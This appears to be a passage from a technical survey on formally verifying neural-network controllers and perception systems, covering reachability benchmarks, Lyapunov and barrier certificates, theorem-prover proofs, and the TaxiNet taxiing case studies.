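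MetaRoom considers how the movement of a robot's camera in a room affects a network that classifies objects into 20 kinds. Three tools settled 99 of the 100 queries, proving 93 and finding counterexamples to six. But each query covers a movement of only about 0.01 millimetres in either direction, so a one-metre path would take about 50,000 queries.

The camera moves along one line or turns about one axis, so a single number determines the whole image. The benchmark query also omits this dependence, letting all 5,376 input values vary independently within their limits. A proof still covers the real movement, because every real image lies within those limits, but a counterexample may combine pixel values that no camera position produces.

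### Boxes, corners and runways

When an aircraft uses a camera to land, the runway's position in the image matters more than its label. A common measure of how accurately a network predicts that position is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and correct bounding boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of 1 means that the boxes match exactly.

IoU is hard to bound because its numerator and denominator both depend on the predicted box. Suppose the correct box is 10 by 10 and the prediction is exact except for its right edge, which can lie anywhere from 9 to 11. The shared area is between 90 and 100, and the total area is between 100 and 110. Treating these ranges as independent gives a lower limit of 90/110, or about 0.82. The true minimum is 0.9, because the smallest shared area and the largest total area never occur together. If the requirement is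 an IoU of at least 0.85, the prediction always meets it, but the limit of 0.82 is too low to prove this.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, developed a way to bound IoU that works with existing verifiers. The team, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, tested it on runway detection during landing and on handwritten digits, and reports better results than with a basic interval method. Such a proof limits the position error, which YOLO's specification does not, but the aircraft still has to calculate its own position from the box.

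Other researchers verify networks that locate keypoints, such as the corners of a runway, from which software can calculate an aircraft's position and orientation. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents data sets for automated landing, mentions work by Kouvaros and others that proves robustness for such networks.

A specification can limit each keypoint's error separately or limit all the errors together. If the runway appears 100 pixels wide, moving its left and right edges outwards by 2 pixels each changes the estimated distance by about 4%. If both edges move 2 pixels to the right, the width and the estimated distance stay the same. Separate limits of 2 pixels allow both errors, although only the first changes the estimated distance. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) develops verification for specifications that cover the keypoints jointly.

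### Few parameters, at the price of a sensor model

The table compares the cases by what the verifier may vary. It also includes another VNN-COMP benchmark, in which one network generates a picture of a vehicle at a given distance ahead and a second network estimates that distance from the picture.

| Case | Inputs that vary | What they stand for | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | Distance, angles, speeds | 186 of 186 settled |
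| Wildfire, strength | 1 | Strength of the fire | 2,011 of 2,011 settled |
| Wildfire, blur | 4 | Position, blur, strength | 760 of 2,011 settled |
| Generated vehicle pictures | 5 | Distance, plus four numbers for the surroundings | 20 of 21 settled |
| MetaRoom | 5,376 | Pixel ranges from a tiny camera movement | 99 of 100 settled |
| YOLO | 8,112 | Pixel noise | 66 of 72 settled |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | Pixel noise | 36 of 45 settled, none proved |

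A query is easier to interpret when it keeps physical parameters, because an engineer can judge whether a given amount of blur is realistic but not whether a given pattern of pixel noise is.

The effect on difficulty is less consistent. With few inputs, verifiers settled nearly all the queries about ACAS Xu, fire strength and generated pictures, even though some of the picture networks have tens of millions of parameters. The blur queries are a clear exception. Their four inputs pass through an extra network with 256 hidden neurons before they reach the detector, and the allowed ranges of blur and strength, which are confidential, may be wide. Conversely, verifiers settled over 90% of the MetaRoom and YOLO queries despite their thousands of inputs, probably because such small changes leave most neurons stable. Having few inputs therefore helps, but the width of their ranges and the complexity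 of the sensor model also matter.

The proofs also rely on the sensor model being accurate. It represents fire strength by scaling a fixed pattern, which assumes that a growing fire keeps its shape and never saturates the camera. Proofs about the vehicle pictures, like those about the slanted digits described earlier, cover only images that a trained generator can produce.

ACAS Xu's networks receive distances and speeds directly, and *From Decoupled to Coupled* notes that networks with such inputs are relatively straightforward to verify. However, another part of the aircraft has to calculate these values from raw sensor data, and the proofs don't cover its errors.

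Some controllers work directly from camera images, with no separate perception component. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) say that a central difficulty in verifying camera-guided landing is the lack of a mathematical model linking the aircraft's position to the image. Their framework, *NNLander-VeriF*, extends the controller network so that a question about the whole landing becomes several ordinary robustness queries. Data for checking a model of the camera image against real flights is also scarce. *LARD 2.0* notes that studies of camera-based landing typically rely on private data or on images from a single simulator.

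## Closed-loop proofs when the controller reads the state directly

The open-loop proofs about ACAS Xu concern the advice a network gives, not whether following it keeps two aircraft apart. To prove that the aircraft stay apart, a tool has to model the network and the aircraft together over time. This is easiest when the controller directly receives numbers for the state of the system it controls, such as positions, speeds and angles.

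*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines the two usual requirements for such systems. A reach property holds if every starting state leads into a goal set at some step. An avoid property holds if no starting state ever leads into an unsafe set.

### Alternating between the network and the plant

Most digital controllers read the state at fixed intervals, compute a command and hold it until the next reading. A reachability tool follows the same cycle:

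1. It starts with a set that contains every allowed starting state.
2. It bounds the network's output over that set, using methods such as CROWN or zonotopes.
3. It bounds the motion of the plant until the next reading, for every state in the set and every command in the computed range.
4. It checks that none of the states along the way is unsafe.
5. It takes the set of possible end states as the new starting set and repeats the cycle until the time limit.

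Suppose a cart is x metres from its target and a network commands its velocity:

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

This equals −x for every x. The controller holds each command for half a second, so the cart's next position is x + 0.5u. The cart starts between 1 and 2 m from the target.

In the first step, u lies between −2 and −1. The lowest possible end position combines the lowest x with the lowest u, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. The highest combines the highest x with the highest u, which gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. In the second step, x lies between 0 and 1.5 and u between −1.5 and 0, so the cart ends between −0.75 and 1.5.

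The real cart halves its distance at every step, so it is between 0.5 and 1 m away after the first step and between 0.25 and 0.5 m after the second. The true range shrinks at each step, while the computed range grows by half. After ten steps, the computed range is about 58 m wide and the true one about a millimetre.

The error arises because the tool combines x = 1 with u = −2, a command that the network gives only at x = 2. Interval bounds lose information in the same way inside a network, but here the loss recurs at every control step. If there were a wall at −0.5 m, the tool could not rule out a crash after the second step, although the cart never passes its target. The verdict would be "unknown", because an overlap with the unsafe set does not refute the property without an actual run that violates it. CORA looks for such a run by simulation and then recomputes it with sets, because ordinary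 simulation has numerical errors.

### Keeping the computed set small

One remedy is to split the starting set. If the tool treats starting distances of 1 to 1.5 m and 1.5 to 2 m separately, the two results after the second step together cover −0.25 to 1, which no longer includes the wall. Splitting takes a lot of computation when the state has many dimensions.

A better remedy is to track how each quantity depends on the starting state. If the tool stores the command as u = −x, the next position is exactly 0.5x and the one after that is exactly 0.25x. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls analysis "concrete" if it computes a new set at each step and "symbolic" if it treats several steps as one problem.

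Real plants involve sines, products and other nonlinear terms, so some error remains. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, sets whose points depend polynomially on their coefficients, and passes them through both the network and the plant. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach describe the plant with Taylor models, each a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. CROWN-Reach combines these symbolically with CROWN's linear bounds on the network. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early methods that passed results from network tools to existing plant tools often had large over-approximation errors.

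Other tools encode the network and the plant together as a mixed-integer program. This keeps the dependence between time steps, but Akinwande and colleagues note that it does not scale to large networks. Their tool, CLIPPER, unrolls the run into a single graph with one copy of the controller per step. It puts linear bounds on both the neurons and the equations of motion, and uses branch and bound on both. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools, although the graph grows with each step.

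### Cruise control in ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP 2026 ran four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks, using the same hardware. The organisers publish verdicts and running times but chose not to rank the tools. The controllers are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

In the cruise-control benchmark, Sasaki and colleagues model each car's acceleration a by

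rate of change of a = −2a + 2 · command − 0.0001 · v²

where v is the car's speed. The first two terms make the acceleration approach the command with a delay of about half a second, and the last is air drag. The network receives the set speed of 30 m/s, the desired time gap of 1.4 s, its own car's speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed.

The starting ranges are narrow except for the position of the car ahead:

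| Quantity | Car ahead | Following car |
|---|---|---|
| Position (m) | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed (m/s) | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 0 | 0 |

The car ahead then brakes with a command of −2, and for 5 seconds the gap must stay above the speed-dependent limit from the first section. CORA proved this in 3.2 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 2.9 and JuliaReach in 0.5. immrax took 0.1 seconds on its version of the problem, in which the controller reacts continuously.

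A network that always output zero, keeping the following car at constant speed, would also satisfy this property. In the worst starting case, the gap is 79 m, the car ahead drives at 32 m/s and the following car at 30.2 m/s. With that network, the gap after 5 seconds would be about 67 m, while the required gap would be about 52 m. The car would first break the rule after about 6.6 seconds. The proof therefore rules out dangerous behaviour such as speeding up towards the other car, but it does not show that the controller brakes in time, because the 5 seconds end before braking is necessary.

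### Where the tools differ

On most benchmarks, the tools that reached a verdict agreed. The table lists the main cases in which one tool failed, needed much more time or analysed a different problem. A dash means the tool reported no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax (continuous control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | Proved, 4.1 s | Proved, 0.6 s | Proved, 4.1 s | Refuted |
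| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Undecided | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s | – |
| Quadrotor altitude | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Undecided | – |
| Navigation, standard training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved | – |
| Navigation, robust training | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 7.6 s | Proved, 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Undecided | – | Undecided | – |

No tool is best on every system. On the quadrotor, CORA was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, which split the starting set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only after its developers made each starting range 100 times narrower. On the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach found a proof, but CORA reached no verdict.

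In the navigation benchmark, the controller's training greatly affects how much work the proof takes. A robot starts near the point (3, 3), must avoid a square obstacle between 1 and 2 on both axes, and must be in a goal region around the origin after 6 seconds. The benchmark has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The standard controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The robust controller was trained on sets of possible states rather than single points, an approach related to certified training of classifiers. CORA's proof took 412 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. CROWN-Reach needed 640 parts for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one.

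Progress from year to year is slow. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the returning tools gave essentially the same verdicts, although JuliaReach became much faster on several benchmarks. Specifications are still plain text files, so each team has to translate them into its own tool's input and may introduce errors. VNN-LIB reduces this risk for open-loop queries.

### How the model decides the verdict

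A small change in the plant model can reverse the verification result for VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Once a second, one of nine small networks chooses an advisory. An intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the descending aircraft, and the altitude difference must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds.

Advice such as "do not descend" lets the pilot choose among three upward accelerations, about 8.1, 9.4 and 10.7 ft/s². With an initial climb rate of −22.5 ft/s, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the property for a pilot who always takes the middle option. They refuted it for a pilot who always takes the worst option, the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder.

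The equations of motion show how close the two cases are. The table's values hold if the network advises against descending from the first second onwards. That assumption is consistent with all eight verdicts the two tools reported for the four initial climb rates and two pilot models.

| Time (s) | Altitude difference, middle acceleration (ft) | Altitude difference, worst acceleration (ft) |
|---|---|---|
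| 0 | 129.0 | 129.0 |
| 1 | 111.2 | 110.5 |
| 2 | 102.8 | 100.1 |
| 3 | 103.8 | 97.7 |

A difference of 1.3 ft/s² in the pilot's response determines whether the property is proved or refuted. The original requirement covers every choice the pilot may make, so the refutation shows that it fails, while the proof applies only to one idealised pilot. JuliaReach analysed only the middle acceleration. The aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing their horizontal separation and the check ends after ten, so the refutation does not describe a near-collision.

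Whether a property holds can also depend on how often the controller updates its command. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the controller must keep the pendulum within 1 radian of upright from 0.5 seconds to 1 second after the start. The three tools that model a command every 0.05 seconds proved this. immrax models a continuous controller, and a simulation of that system from the edge of the starting set misses the 0.5-second deadline. Both results can be correct because the systems are different. On a satellite-like attitude benchmark, immrax's result is unclear because Sasaki and colleagues list the property as refuted in their table but describe it as verified in the text.

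In other cases, the verdict depends on the starting set. CartPole requires a controller to balance a pole on a cart and keep the position, angle and angular speed within 0.001 of zero between 8 and 10 seconds after the start. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the tool has to follow 500 control steps. Only CORA produced a proof, and only after its developers cut each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its original width, which left 2.6% of the original set.

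Spacecraft docking fails for a different reason. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that rises with its distance from the target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance

CORA's simulations looked stable, but the reachable set it computed "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear specification. The starting set also leaves hardly any room for error. It allows speeds of up to 0.396 m/s at a point where the limit is 0.403 m/s, so an enclosure that overestimates the speed there by 2% fails. When JuliaReach's developers halved the allowed starting velocities, their tool proved the property in about 7 seconds.

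### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

All of these proofs hold only up to a time limit. A certificate avoids the limit by checking a condition on a single step for every state in a region, instead of following the system through a long run.

For stability, the certificate is a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the conditions for a system that moves from state x to state g(x) and should settle at x*:

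V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x

V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than x*

For the cart, V(x) = x² works because the next position is x/2, so V falls to a quarter of its value. When V and the controller are both networks, the second condition is a query about one large network that contains the controller, the plant and two copies of V. α,β-CROWN can answer it like any open-loop query.

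The conditions are guaranteed to hold only while the state stays in the region the verifier checked. Engineers therefore look for a level c such that all states with V(x) < c lie inside that region. Since V keeps falling, a run that starts with V(x) < c cannot leave the region.

At x* itself both sides of the second condition are zero, so a strict inequality fails there. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance. Their example code checks

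V(g(x)) − V(x) + 0.1 · V(x) < 0.000001

which guarantees that V falls to about 0.00001, but not to zero. The system ends up very near its target, and the proof leaves open what it does there.

The quadrotor benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026, LSNC-ReLU, tests whether Lyapunov conditions hold on randomly chosen rings of the form c1 < V(x) < c2. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark's creators trained the controller and V with verification in mind. Even so, tools found counterexamples for at least nine of the 80 queries, so the conditions fail somewhere in those rings. Proofs for the remaining rings prove stability only if the rings cover every level below c.

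For safety, the certificate, often called a barrier function, marks out a set S of states with two properties:

- No state in S violates the safety constraint.
- From every state in S, the next state is also in S.

The second property is forward invariance, which means that a system that starts in S stays safe for as long as it runs. For the cart, S could be all positions from −2 to 2. Plain interval bounds put the next position between −3 and 3, which is too wide to prove that the cart stays in S. If the tool splits S at zero, the network is linear on each side, and the next position lies between 0 and 1 on one side and between −1 and 0 on the other. Both ranges are inside S, so the cart stays in S forever, whereas the step-by-step calculation was useless after ten steps.

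The difficult part is finding a suitable V or S. Developers usually train a network to serve as one, use the verifier to look for counterexamples, and train again on those. The cersyve benchmark contains safety certificates for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each task has one certificate straight from initial training and one that the benchmark's creators refined afterwards. Each query covers the whole bounded state space rather than small regions around examples, and the network file includes the plant, the controller and the safety constraint.

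### Whole-system proofs in a theorem prover

The proof about the car in a crosswind avoids a time limit in another way, by using a theorem prover for the plant and a verifier only for the network. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) extended the Vehicle language to export the network's verified property, ψ, as a lemma to four provers (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra). They completed the crosswind proof in each of them. Samuel Teuber and others had earlier joined the two halves of such proofs on paper. Daggitt and colleagues note that reachability tools rarely get beyond a few hundred steps.

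Their second case is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. The network receives the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs the next dose. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit. A single dose D contributes

C(D, t) = D · ka / (Vd · (ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t))

after time t, where ka and ke describe how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug and Vd is the volume of blood. This contribution rises to a peak and then falls.

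The proof assumes that doses are far enough apart for each one to have passed its peak before the next. When the patient gets a new dose, the contributions of all earlier doses are therefore falling. The total can never exceed the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose, which gives the property ψ:

current concentration + peak of the new dose ≤ safe limit

In the example that Daggitt and colleagues export to Rocq, ka is 4.5, ke is 3.5, Vd is 10 and the limit is 30. The peak is then about 0.0415 per unit of dose, so at a concentration of 20 the network may give at most about 240 units. The verifier Marabou proved ψ for a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. The rest of the argument, an induction over the number of doses, took about 1,200 lines of Rocq.

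ψ rules out overdoses but not underdoses. A network that never gave any drug would satisfy it, so the proof says nothing about whether the treatment works. As with the earlier Agda export, the provers do not check the verifier's answer. The generated Rocq file simply states the network's property as an axiom.

This approach is hard to compare with reachability analysis because nobody has yet applied Vehicle to the ARCH-COMP benchmarks. Those benchmarks would require nonlinear conditions on the network, and the solvers that can handle such conditions do not yet support VNN-LIB 2.0. The theorem-prover examples also have much simpler dynamics than a quadrotor, and a person had to find ψ by understanding the plant.

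### What each proof assumes about the plant

| Proof | Time covered | Assumptions about the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability in ARCH-COMP | Fixed, from 0.4 to 40 seconds | The equations and their constants are exact; only the unicycle benchmark adds an unknown disturbance to the motion |
| LSNC-ReLU | Unlimited, if the conditions hold on the whole region | A small trained network moves exactly as the quadrotor does |
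| cersyve | Unlimited, for states in the certified set | The dynamics built into the network file are exact |
| Car in a crosswind | Unlimited | The car moves in discrete steps; the wind shifts by at most 1 per step |
| Drug dosing | Unlimited | The body acts as a single volume of blood; ka, ke and Vd stay constant; doses come at regular intervals |

The assumptions behind a proof with no time limit must hold for longer than those behind a five-second proof. If a patient's kidneys begin to fail, for example, the body eliminates the drug more slowly, so ke falls and the dosing proof no longer applies.

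Engineers can allow for some modelling error by adding a disturbance to the equations, which makes the computed sets larger. A Lyapunov function V must then fall by more than the error could raise it. Close to the target, V barely falls, so with any fixed error the proof can show only that the system stays near the target.

Discrete-step models also leave out what happens between steps, so the state could briefly violate a requirement that holds at every reading. The four ARCH-COMP tools cover the time between readings on most benchmarks, but VerticalCAS and the crosswind proof consider only whole steps.

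In nearly all of these systems, the controller receives the exact state. The crosswind proof is an exception, since it allows for sensor error.

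## One camera-guided aircraft verified in several ways

A controller that works from camera images never receives the exact state, so reachability tools cannot analyse it directly. Researchers have tried several workarounds on the same example, TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline while it taxis.

A camera on the right wing photographs the ground ahead. From each picture, a neural network estimates the distance p from the centreline, in metres, and the heading error θ, which is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline, in degrees. A simple rule then sets the steering angle. In one study the rule is

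φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

An aircraft that is 5 m off centre and points straight ahead therefore steers 3.7 degrees back towards the centreline. The plant model is just as short. At speed v, with a distance L between the front and back wheels,

rate of change of p = v · sin θ

rate of change of θ = (v/L) · tan φ

The studies that use these equations set v to 5 m/s and L to 5 m.

If p and θ were known exactly, this would be an easy reachability problem. As with camera-guided landing, the difficulty is that no equation gives the images the camera can produce at a given position. The same spot looks different at noon and at dusk, in rain, next to a skid mark, or between two dashes of the centreline. In terms of the embedding gap, the embedding is the camera and everything in front of it. Every study must replace the missing equation with something else, and the meaning of its result depends largely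 on that choice.

### Searching a simulator for failures

Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for failures in simulation. For each run, VerifAI set the starting position, heading, clouds, rain and time of day. The flight simulator X-Plane then rendered the camera images and simulated the aircraft's motion for 30 seconds.

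Many runs started up to 8 m off centre, so the team relaxed the requirement for them. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and then stay there. Only 55.2% of about 4,000 random runs met this weaker requirement, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%.

Some causes were easy to find. The network did badly in dim morning light, and the aircraft veered off at about 1,450 m, where a crossing runway hides the markings. Performance was also erratic on clear afternoons but not on cloudy ones. The team suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon, and the erratic behaviour disappeared when they turned shadows off in the simulator. They also repeated the failed runs with the true p and θ in place of the network's estimates. All of these runs succeeded, so the network's estimates had caused every failure.

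Retraining on pictures from the same wide range of conditions raised the best version's pass rate to 83% and cut the share of runs that left the runway to 0.6%, but that version still failed at the crossing. Pilots would recognise the conditions behind these failures from real airports.

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, looked for failures caused by pixel noise. They used a much smaller network, with 32 ReLUs, and shrank each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels. In 400 ordinary simulations, the aircraft was never more than about 1 m off centre after 20 seconds.

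The next test altered the camera images. Once per second, the verifier Marabou searched for the image change that would alter the steering command most, with each pixel changing by at most δ. A tree search chose the direction of the steering change at each step. On the scale used for δ, black and white differ by 1. With δ = 0.028, or about 7 brightness levels out of 255, the aircraft left the taxiway after 26 steps. With δ = 0.027, the search found no failure.

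Random noise was far less effective than the tree search. At δ = 0.035, it never moved the aircraft more than 5 m off centre, even when the team drew 5,000 random disturbances per step and kept the worst. The tree search succeeded at that size by swinging the aircraft right and then sharply left, steering it across the centreline in the gap between two dashes. The same disturbances failed from starting points where the aircraft crossed at a dash.

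### A generative network in place of the camera

A proof needs a model that covers a whole set of positions and pictures at once. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) built one by training a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 X-Plane pictures of a 200-metre stretch of runway. In a GAN, a generator learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot tell apart from the training examples.

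The generator takes p, θ and two extra numbers that represent everything else in the image, such as where the dashes fall. Its output is the controller's input, so the two networks form a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. This combined network takes the state as input directly, and existing closed-loop tools can analyse it.

The generator's original design contained layers that most verifiers did not support, so the team trained a plainer network, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs each, to imitate it. The pictures also contained artefacts when the extra numbers were close to −1 or 1, so the team limited those numbers to the range from −0.8 to 0.8.

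The analysis divided the aircraft's positions and headings into a grid of 128 by 128 cells, bounded the steering command in each cell and computed which cells the aircraft could reach next. If the aircraft started within 10 m of the centreline and 10 degrees of straight ahead, it was always in a small region near the centre after 16 seconds. The set of reachable cells then stopped changing, so the aircraft can never leave that region in the model. The analysis was inconclusive for starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing further outwards.

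The computed region was larger than necessary, partly because the method rounds outwards to whole cells at every step. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), Cai, Fan and Bak reduced this error by treating two control steps as one large network and tracking how the command depends on the state. The final region shrank from 661 cells to 240. In their reproduction, the older method took 22 seconds to settle rather than 16.

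α,β-CROWN failed on this task because its first rough bounds on the steering angle were so wide that the tangent became infinite. The exact star sets of nnenum worked, but only because the network was small and used nothing but ReLUs.

### Error rates in place of the camera

Boeing's full network has 24 layers and reads colour pictures of 360 by 200 pixels. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoided analysing it at all. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network is wrong. They grouped positions into five classes and headings into three, ran the network on 11,108 pictures from Boeing and counted its answers. For headings, the rates were:

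| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These rates, together with equally coarse models of the controller and the aircraft, define a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The probabilistic model checker PRISM computes the chance that the aircraft gets more than 8 m off centre, or turns by more than 35 degrees, within a given number of steps. For 30 steps, this takes less than a tenth of a second.

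The probabilities for the first few moves can be calculated by hand from the published rates. An aircraft that starts centred and straight has a 61% chance of getting the correct command, which is to go straight, a 27% chance of being told to turn right and a 12% chance of being told to turn left. Its chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves is about 0.9%, nearly all of it from drifting to the right, where the network's heading estimates are least accurate.

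This calculation draws a fresh error at every step. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that it assumes the pictures are independent samples from a fixed distribution. The VerifAI results make this doubtful, because a shadow or a runway crossing causes errors on many pictures in a row. A network that misreads one picture in ten at random is much safer than one that misreads every picture on one afternoon in ten, yet both would produce the same table.

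### A camera built from geometry

Generators and error tables have a common weakness, which Santa Cruz and Shoukry pointed out in 2022: researchers check them against the camera only on samples. For landing, they wrote down the camera itself. In an ideal pinhole camera, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears in the picture at the horizontal position

constant · X/Z + centre

Their runway consists of two straight lines, and their picture has 16 by 16 pixels, each either black or white.

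A ReLU network cannot compute the division X/Z exactly, because all its outputs are piecewise linear. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore described the aircraft's state by where the ends of a runway line appear in the picture, which moves the division out of the network. The network only has to decide which pixels the line crosses. It does this by comparing signs, using the fact that two numbers a and b have the same sign exactly when

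|a + b| = |a| + |b|

Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the whole camera can be written as a ReLU network with weights set by hand. The network needs 68 neurons per pixel for each line, or 34,816 in total for this small picture.

They joined this network to a trained landing controller and checked that the aircraft avoids one unsafe region over 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. They report verification times for only some of the 4,096 regions of the state space, with an average of 76 seconds per region. At that rate, verifying all of them would take about 3.6 days.

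The model reproduces an ideal pinhole camera exactly, but it omits image noise, lighting and weather. It also doesn't cover the dim mornings, the shadow or the runway crossing that caused TaxiNet to fail in simulation.

### Emergency braking and world models

Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder benchmark, in which a car must stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle. A network estimates the distance from a camera image, and a controller sets the brakes 20 times a second. The benchmark divides distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells and uses a GAN to generate the images.

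Simulations produced collisions in 3,463 cells. The controller could not have prevented most of them, because full braking in this model gives about 7.9 m/s², which is too weak to avoid a collision in roughly 32% of the state space.

Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe when they analysed one step at a time, not even for a car that is barely moving 60 m away. Such a car covers at most 1.5 cm in a step, but the cells are 60 cm long, so rounding outwards means the car in the model can jump one cell forward at every step until it crashes. They proved 2,669 cells safe by analysing three steps at once, which left 3,868 undecided. Slowing the controller to five decisions per second reduced the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%, but also made the car slightly less safe in simulation.

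In September 2026, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, who developed CLIPPER, settled the remaining cells in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They combined forward analysis with backward analysis, which computes the states from which a collision is possible. Backward analysis alone decided 3,774 of the 6,536 cells they proved safe.

| Source of pictures | Verification by | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
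|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The last row uses a new kind of image model called a world model, a network that learns to reproduce what a system's sensors would record. It generates an image from the car's state and the height of the sun, which can vary from 0 to 90 degrees. The height of the sun has a physical meaning, unlike the extra numbers of a GAN. The proof lets the sun jump between frames, so it also covers sequences that cannot occur. The world model in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) is deterministic. It generates only one image for each state, so it leaves out variation such as the sun's height.

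Akinwande and colleagues compared the generated images with simulator frames that they had kept out of their own training data. The pixel error is a root mean square on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity measures how well the generated images preserve shapes, and a score of 1 means the two images are identical.

| Task | Image model | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
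| Taxiing | GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The world models outperform the GAN in every comparison, even in taxiing, where the GAN was trained on the test frames. The colour comparison is less fair because the world model received the true height of the sun for each frame, while the GAN's extra numbers stayed at the middle of their range. The GAN may also have been trained on different scenes.

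For taxiing, Akinwande and colleagues only measured the pictures and produced no new proof. For braking, the only benchmark they settled completely uses the grey GAN, which has the lowest structural similarity in the table. That GAN's four extra numbers stay within 0.01 of zero, so its pictures of a given distance must have varied very little.

The colour result is unfinished mainly because the team lacked computing time. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells, and they estimate that the whole benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. They also replaced the benchmark's attention-based perception network with a convolutional one. With about ten GPU-hours for each network, their procedure proved 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network was better for driving because its distance estimates were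 off by 0.17 m on average, compared with 0.38 m for the convolutional network.

### What each result covers

| Study | What the result covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | A pass rate over about 4,000 runs; no proof | X-Plane's pictures resemble real ones |
| Julian and colleagues | No failure found for pixel changes of 0.027; no proof | As above, and the only disturbance is pixel noise |
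| Sydney Katz and colleagues | Every start within 10 m and 10 degrees, for all later times | The camera produces only pictures that the generator can draw |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | The probability of failure within a number of steps, from one starting point | Error rates never change, and errors at successive steps are independent |
| Santa Cruz and Shoukry | One unsafe region during landing, for 20 steps | A pinhole camera, a runway made of two lines, no noise |
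| Akinwande and colleagues, grey | 6,536 cells, until the car stops | Pictures come from a GAN with almost no variation |
| Akinwande and colleagues, colour | 4,677 cells, until the car stops | Pictures come from a world model in which only the sun changes |

### Whether proofs about generated pictures hold for real ones

The generator-based proofs cover generated pictures, which no real aircraft or car will ever see. Cai and colleagues write that safety with a GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world, and Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects their image model to the camera. The world models and the taxiing GAN also learned from simulator pictures, so there is one gap between the generator and the simulator and another between the simulator and the real airport or road.

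To measure the first gap, Sydney Katz and colleagues computed the closest picture their generator can produce to each training picture. This distance suits a proof better than the pixel errors in the table above, because a proof covers everything the generator can produce, not just one picture per state. If every real picture lay within a distance r of some generated one, and the proof also allowed for any change of size up to r, the result would carry over to the real pictures. The team left this combination for future work.

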